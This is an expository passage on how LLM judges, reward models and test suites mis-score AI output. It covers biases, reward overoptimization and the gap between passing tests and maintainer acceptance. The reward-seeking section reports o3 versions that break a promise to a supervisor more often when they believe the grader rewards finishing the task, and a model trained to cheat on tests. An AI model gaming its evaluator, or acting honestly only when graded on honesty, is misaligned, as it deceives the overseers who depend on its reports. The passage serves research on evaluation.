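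To test the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs and picked whichever answer came first for 30%. GPT-3.5 picked whichever came first for 50% of pairs, and Claude v1 did so for 75%. Claude v1 was partly responding to the name "Assistant A", and its preference for the first answer disappeared when the assistants had other names.

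The cause of this order effect is uncertain, though Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text. Order matters most when there is little else to distinguish the answers. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent for 99% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, but for only 68% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude v1. They were also far more consistent on maths and coding questions (86%) than on humanities questions (36%).

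Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that five judges from 2024 and 2025 showed almost no preference between two identical answers, and concluded that order bias is now negligible. But that test is too easy, because judges from 2023 also rated identical answers as ties, yet were inconsistent when the answers were merely similar.

Position bias still appears in harder tests. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed three recent models 500 pairs of Arena answers in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent verdicts for 87% of pairs, Gemma 4 for 84% and gpt-oss-120b for 80%. In a test on pairs of stories, @LechMazur (2026) found that even the model with the fewest flips followed the order in 20% of cases. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four LLMs made 8,000 comparisons of dictionary definitions and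 chose the first definition 65.7% of the time.

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, but this wastes the verdicts that flip. Warning the judge instead is less reliable. In Yin and colleagues' test, a warning made two judges more consistent and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that one such instruction overcorrected, with the judge then choosing option A only 26.6% of the time in a set-up that had been more balanced.

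### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so length is a reasonable clue to quality, but judges probably learn to rely on it too much. Zheng and colleagues tested this by adding a reworded copy of every list item to 23 answers that contained a numbered list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 9%.

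Newer judges differ. Soumik showed them 50 pairs of answers in which one was the other expanded to nearly three times its length. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
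| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

These results contradict one of Soumik's own main claims, that every judge prefers concise answers. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could tell when extra length was useful. The size of the bias depends heavily on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost none in 21 judges.

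### Taking length out of the score

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. Its designers at first did not correct for length because people also liked longer answers, but this let developers raise a model's score by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

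Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, d is the length difference between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because tanh flattens out at 1, an extra hundred words count for less when an answer is already much longer than the other. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction, γ, and how differently the two models respond to it, ψ.

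Setting d to zero in the fitted formula removes the length term, and averaging the predicted probabilities over all the instructions then gives the win rate at equal lengths. Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and difficulty has no effect. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, its raw win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. At equal lengths it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model appeared better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

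This correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for the increase is modest (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4, which gives short answers, rose 20 places, while several open models that give long answers fell.

The correction lets developers inflate a model's score by cutting its bad answers to a few characters, because the formula then attributes their losses to length. This raised one score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ, which reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

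Chatbot Arena's operators later introduced a similar adjustment, called style control. To the regression that turns votes into ratings, they add the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. They estimate one effect per feature for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model.

The two adjustments also have different purposes. AlpacaEval's adjustment brings a machine's ranking closer to the voters' ranking, and the higher correlation suggests that the judge's ratings depended more on length than the voters' choices did. The Arena's adjustment removes part of the voters' own preference. Neither adjustment separates padding from useful detail, so both may underrate thorough answers.

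### Formatting

Soumik tested the effect of formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content. One answer was in plain prose and the other in markdown, which chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown answers, as the table above shows.

That preference could be sensible if the formatting made the answers easier to read. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that the four judges overvalue formatting, but two people are too few to show how much readers value it.

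Formatting matters much less when one answer is wrong. Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers and made the wrong answer more appealing in various ways. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right one.

| What the wrong answer had | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Greater length | 94% | 95% | 76% |
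| Confident wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Invented citations | 79% | 71% | 51% |

Formatting may therefore mainly break ties, at least on the maths problems in Yin and colleagues' test. Invented citations misled the judges far more. Gemma 4 did no better than chance against them, and not knowing the answers is unlikely to be the main reason, because the test of confident wording drew on the same set of questions. Telling the judges to beware of false authority raised their accuracy to 91%, 83% and 75%.

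### Preference for a judge's own text

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did. For Claude v1, the gap was about 25 points. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers. The researchers said they had too little data to tell whether this was a real bias.

A lenient judge can appear to favour its own answers. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was. But Mistral Large also scored three other models an average of 6.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. That leaves about 6 points of the 12.8-point difference as possible favouritism, and Mistral Large still ranked itself below two other models.

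Even after this adjustment, the judge may be right to prefer its own text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may do so simply because that text is better. Work in 2025 separated this explanation from bias by using questions with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 200 problems where exactly one of the two is right. The judge's answer is right on 120 of them, and it picks its own answer on 140.

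| | Problems | Judge chooses its own answer | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 120 | 114 | 5% |
| The rival's answer is right | 80 | 26 | 33% |

The judge picks its own answer 70% of the time, and most of those choices are correct. But it makes far more errors in its own favour than in the rival's, which suggests a problem. This doesn't prove that it favours its own writing, because a model that got a problem wrong may repeat the mistake when judging. To check, researchers could replace its wrong answers with another model's answers that contain the same mistakes. If the judge picks those as often as it picked its own, the cause is the shared mistake rather than self-preference.

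One proposed explanation for self-preference is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they find predictable. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and text from models with similar training may be too. This would help explain the favouritism towards whole model families that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions. In that case, neither hiding which model wrote each answer nor using a different judge from the same family would help.

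Recent results on self-preference vary widely. Piaget and colleagues report self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points on dictionary definitions, though this figure could include some correct preferences. Judges didn't consistently favour their own model family on Soumik's pairs of Gemini and Claude answers.

### Flaws in the human votes

All these comparisons with people depend on the assumption that human preferences are a good standard. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, then asked crowdworkers to mark whether each answer contained factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

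| Tone of the answers | With factual errors, according to crowdworkers | With factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing for. Their percentages also seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the differences between tones in their column could be due to chance. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the authoritative answers.

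Other crowdworkers rated the same answers for overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered such ratings more than any other type of error, and that factual errors had much less effect. Crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

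In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found similar priorities in LLM judges. They altered one model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and measured how much of its score the model lost.

| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
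| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

People might also reject the sarcastic answers, because the instruction was to make them obnoxious and irritating. Penalising brevity nearly five times as much as a false statement is harder to defend. The judge in this test was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current judges may be stricter about facts.

Feuer and colleagues also compared how several benchmarks scored eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's, two benchmarks whose questions have correct answers. Chatbot Arena's correlations with those two were 0.65 and 0.68. These results are consistent with judges and voters both rewarding style, though eight models are too few to be confident about the differences.

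### When judges and voters share a bias

A judge's high agreement with people can hide a bias they share. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is better presented in 60 pairs and the wrong answer in the other 40. If voters always choose the better-presented answer, two judges would compare with them as follows.

| Judge | Agreement with voters | Right answers chosen |
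|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the better-presented answer | 100% | 60% |
| Always chooses the right answer | 60% | 100% |

A developer who chose the judge that agreed most with voters would choose the worse judge. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the voters' error is systematic. A correction like AlpacaEval's wouldn't help either if its success is measured by agreement with those voters.

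People and LLM judges share some biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both. Confident wording may affect them differently. It hid errors from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers but rarely fooled the LLM judges that Yin and colleagues tested. The two studies used different tasks, so the results don't prove that LLM judges resist confident wording better than people do. If LLM judges do, some of their disagreement with voters reflects better judgment.

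Questions with known answers can reveal a shared bias, but many chat requests have no single right answer. For those, researchers can vary an answer's presentation without changing its content, then measure whether judges react more strongly than people, as Soumik did with formatting. This doesn't show how much credit good presentation deserves, which depends on the request. For example, a numbered list may improve a recipe but be distracting in a letter of condolence.

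## Reward models: what happens when a system is trained to please the evaluator

An automatic evaluator that overvalues length or formatting does limited harm if it only scores finished answers. But developers also train models on these scores, and the models learn to produce whatever raises them. In a 2020 OpenAI experiment, people liked a model's summaries better after light training of this kind, but heavier training made the summaries worse even as the evaluator's scores kept rising. This can happen even if the evaluator agreed well with people before the model was trained on its scores.

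### From preferences to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model, which developers modify to output a single number instead of text. They fit it to pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that *LitBench* used to turn the scores of two stories into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice a person made. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, so P(A over B) is 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training changes the scores only a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger change, raising B's score and lowering A's.

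Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a request and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Many developers also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used this reward for each summary:

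R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary and β is 0.05, the summary loses 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 points (all logarithms here are natural). The average of log(p_new / p_start) over the trained model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how much training has changed a model.

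### Better at first, then worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries. The method worked well when used in moderation. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

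To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of it, with penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation people liked them less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

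When summaries were chosen by ROUGE score, quality also rose and then fell, but it peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. A better evaluator allowed more optimisation before the decline but did not prevent it. These results are stronger evidence than the fall of Shy-hunyuan-MT in the translation contest, because they come from varying the strength of optimisation within one experiment.

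### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices, optimised outputs against the smaller models, and then scored those outputs with the large one. The experiment therefore measured how far a reward model departs from the evaluator it imitates, rather than how people respond.

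For best-of-n selection, the true reward (the large model's score, set to zero for the starting model) followed

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly the improvement turns into a decline. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where the reward is 2.5, and the whole gain is gone at d = 10.

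The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can also work out how many answers each distance requires.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10^44 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n would need too many answers to be practical long before it did any harm. But b was larger for smaller reward models, and Gao and colleagues saw declines within their limit of 60,000 answers, where d is only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further. One model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a divergence of 250, which makes d about 16. Gao and colleagues found a different curve for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls.

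The best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both improved true rewards. The penalty for drifting, however, had the same effect as stopping training early and did not produce a better model at any given distance.

Some newer methods train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4.

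More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, letting the model drift further brings no more benefit and risks a decline. This study also used a model in place of people, so the human evidence supports the general shape of the curve but not yet either formula.

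### Why agreement can disappear

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting for high scores selects partly for noise, and only half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. But true quality still rises with the score.

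Such a flaw can be almost undetectable before optimisation. Suppose an evaluator ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is useless but contains a trick that earns it the top score. The evaluator would agree with people on 99.8% of random pairs. But in best-of-n selection, it would pick a useless answer whenever at least one of the n contained the trick.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of picking a useless one |
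|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between an evaluator and human judges, because training makes a trick that earns high scores more common. Any agreement measured before training was measured on outputs that training then replaces with others selected for their high scores.

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE's agreement with people depended on how the models writing the summaries were trained, even when those models were not optimised for ROUGE. ROUGE matched labellers on about 57% of pairs from models that imitated human summaries, but on only about 50%, or chance, of pairs from a model trained with human preferences. Their reward models still matched labellers on 62% of pairs from the preference-trained model. Developers can limit the problem by periodically collecting new human preferences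 on the trained model's outputs and refitting the reward model.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length and compared each group's average reward before and after training.

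| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length, the trained models did about as well as those trained with the reward model.

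The win rates come from LLM judges that simulate human preferences and may themselves favour length. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the length-only reward produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add useful detail to reach the target length.

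The WebGPT reward model picked the answer people preferred 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a 0.72 correlation with answer length. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation but cut accuracy to 52.6%, so much of the model's agreement with people may have depended on length. Another change to training reduced the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that at least part of the length bias was unnecessary for that accuracy.

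Larger reward models seem to be less vulnerable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave better results on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style.

### Do benchmark scores predict the result of training?

Training a model with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers compare reward models on preference benchmarks. Each test case is a request with two or more answers, one of which is known to be the best. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores that answer highest.

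Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared measures of reward model quality with human votes. They trained nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward model, then put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

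A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the trained model's ratings, with a correlation of about 0.77, though with only nine models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no relation to the ratings. Agreement with humans on individual items therefore seems to matter more for training than for ranking systems, probably because training uses the score of each answer.

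How a reward model is used also matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between scores on their benchmark and results when the models were used to choose the best of 16 answers. They measured those results mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

With PPO, the relation between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained model's results was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained a model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the trained model came from different base models, even if the reward model scored high. A developer who simply downloads the top-ranked reward model may therefore get little benefit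 from it.

Two reward models with almost equal accuracy can have very different effects on the models trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two LLMs that explain their choice between answers, using each to train the same model. The table gives their results on three benchmarks: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and the human-preference data that Frick and colleagues collected.

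| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |
| Quality of the model trained with it | kept improving | fell sharply |

An evaluator can make the correct choice for an unsound reason. When someone is upset about a failed presentation, for example, it might prefer a kind reply because the reply has bullet points. A model trained on such choices can learn to add bullet points instead of being kind.

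Across seven reward models, Lai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained model, while the share of choices that were correct for sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy may therefore predict quality fairly well in ordinary cases but fail to predict a collapse. Lai and colleagues also used one LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference reasons and to check the reward models' reasons against them.

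*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports still weaker results for benchmarks of individual users' preferences. Rank correlations with PPO outcomes were 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to show whether the benchmarks work.

Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that mistakes affect training in different ways. Misjudging an answer the trained model would never write does little damage, while overrating a bad answer it can easily write may ruin the training.

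### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A model may also learn to work out what its evaluator rewards and aim for that directly. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves like one that serves its users whenever the evaluator and the users want the same thing. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models false beliefs that put the evaluator's wishes in conflict with the users'. They describe this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, and give the details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

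They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They then trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader (the automatic evaluator used in training) that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

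gap = (rate of the style when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the same style when users prefer it)

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison matters because a model taught only that graders like a style might act as if users like it too.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. If the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, that should have affected all the comparisons.

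Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
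|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test might have made it look better behaved. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The coding gap grew unevenly, with mixed results on two of the four main tests. All these versions also lacked the safety training a released model would have, so the results don't show how the public o3 behaves. But the method did detect a known difference in another model. After Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model's average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

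## Software and office work: passing the test against satisfying the person

Test suites became the standard way to score AI-written code, and a common source of rewards in training, because running a program shows whether it works and seems to avoid the length bias and tricks that trouble reward models. But code that passes the tests isn't necessarily acceptable to the people who have to use it. In a 2026 study, project maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of human ones. LLM judges don't solve this problem, because they predict developers' choices only modestly well. In a test with customer-service agents, one judge approved nearly every conversation in which the agent made a forbidden change.

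### What a test decides

The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, uses real problems that people reported on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. An AI agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the patched code must pass the tests that failed before the original developer's fix as well as those that already passed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that people checked for fairness.

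A test's verdict doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and a confident tone or neat formatting can't change it, but it covers only what the tests check. Suppose a function that averages order prices crashes when there are no orders, and the user who reported this wants it to return zero. One patch checks for an empty list and returns zero. Another catches every possible error and returns zero. Both pass, but with the second patch a corrupted order also produces an average price of zero, without a warning. Ordinary tests also don't check whether the code is readable, documented or consistent with the rest of the project.

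Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one specific change, rather than to accept any valid solution. If the original fix displayed "No orders found" and the test checks for those words, an equally good patch with a different message fails, much as a good paraphrase loses points under BLEU. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

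### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

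| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the passing attempts would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. Four attempts is a small sample, though. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, four in a row would fall short about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers.

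In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

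The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this as the human ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model that solved 34% of tasks to the maintainers' satisfaction would score 50%. On average, the models scored 35 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers before this adjustment, and 24 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but satisfied the maintainers on 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By this calculation, maintainers would reject about four in ten patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency. METR's estimate is roughly half.

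The adjustment is only approximate. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which would make the ceiling too high and the models look worse. But fussiness over details doesn't explain the gap. METR also had the maintainers rate how close each patch was to being acceptable. When METR counted patches at least 80% of the way there as successes, about 85% of human patches qualified, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

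Many rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults, where the patch passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which would appear as a large improvement in test results even though the maintainers' acceptance rate barely rose.

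The opposite error, in which a valid patch fails the tests, seems rarer. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. METR hadn't chosen these patches at random.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the differences could come from the reviewers or the projects. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but when METR counted only models that were the best of their time, this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error.

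The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code. All of the models are also now more than a year old. Still, the results show that a test score can greatly overstate how much finished work a model delivers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of maintainers accepting its code only on tasks that take about 8 minutes.

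### Judging web pages

An LLM judge could in principle assess what tests leave out. Web pages are a good way to check this because they have to both work and look right. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) collected 654 requests from a public voting site, each with two AI-built pages. Experts with a software background used the pages and decided which was better or whether they tied. The table shows how often other evaluators agreed with the experts. Always choosing the second page would match the experts 42% of the time.

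| Evaluator | Agreement with the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Human, comparing two pages | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1, comparing code and screenshots | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1, comparing code only | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1, comparing screenshots only | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1, scoring each page separately | 60.9% |
| Agent that uses the pages, scoring each separately | 60.6% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the 17 models tested. It apparently relied mostly on the code, since removing the screenshots lowered its score by less than a point.

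Guidance helped people much more than it helped LLM judges. Without guidance, two experts agreed on 65% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about ties. With a checklist of yes-or-no items for each request, such as whether a button works, they agreed on 92% of another sample. LLM judges comparing two pages did about as well without criteria as with rating scales or these checklists. The experts used checklists to produce the final labels, so the 14-point gap between GPT-4.1 and people might be smaller if measured against the verdicts of unguided experts.

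The automatic judges sometimes erred by taking a request too literally. One request called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labelled "Presentation". The judges marked the requirement as unmet, while people accepted it.

Judges also struggled to tell whether a feature worked. Li and colleagues tested this with 502 checks on web pages. From the code alone, GPT-4.1 recognised 90% of the working features, but only 72% of the features it approved worked. An agent that clicked through the pages was right about 82% of the features it approved but recognised only 70% of the working ones, often because it got lost or misread the page. Each was right on 75% of the checks. When pages were scored separately, combining the agent with GPT-4.1 raised agreement with the experts only from 65.0% to 66.2%.

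### What developers weigh differently

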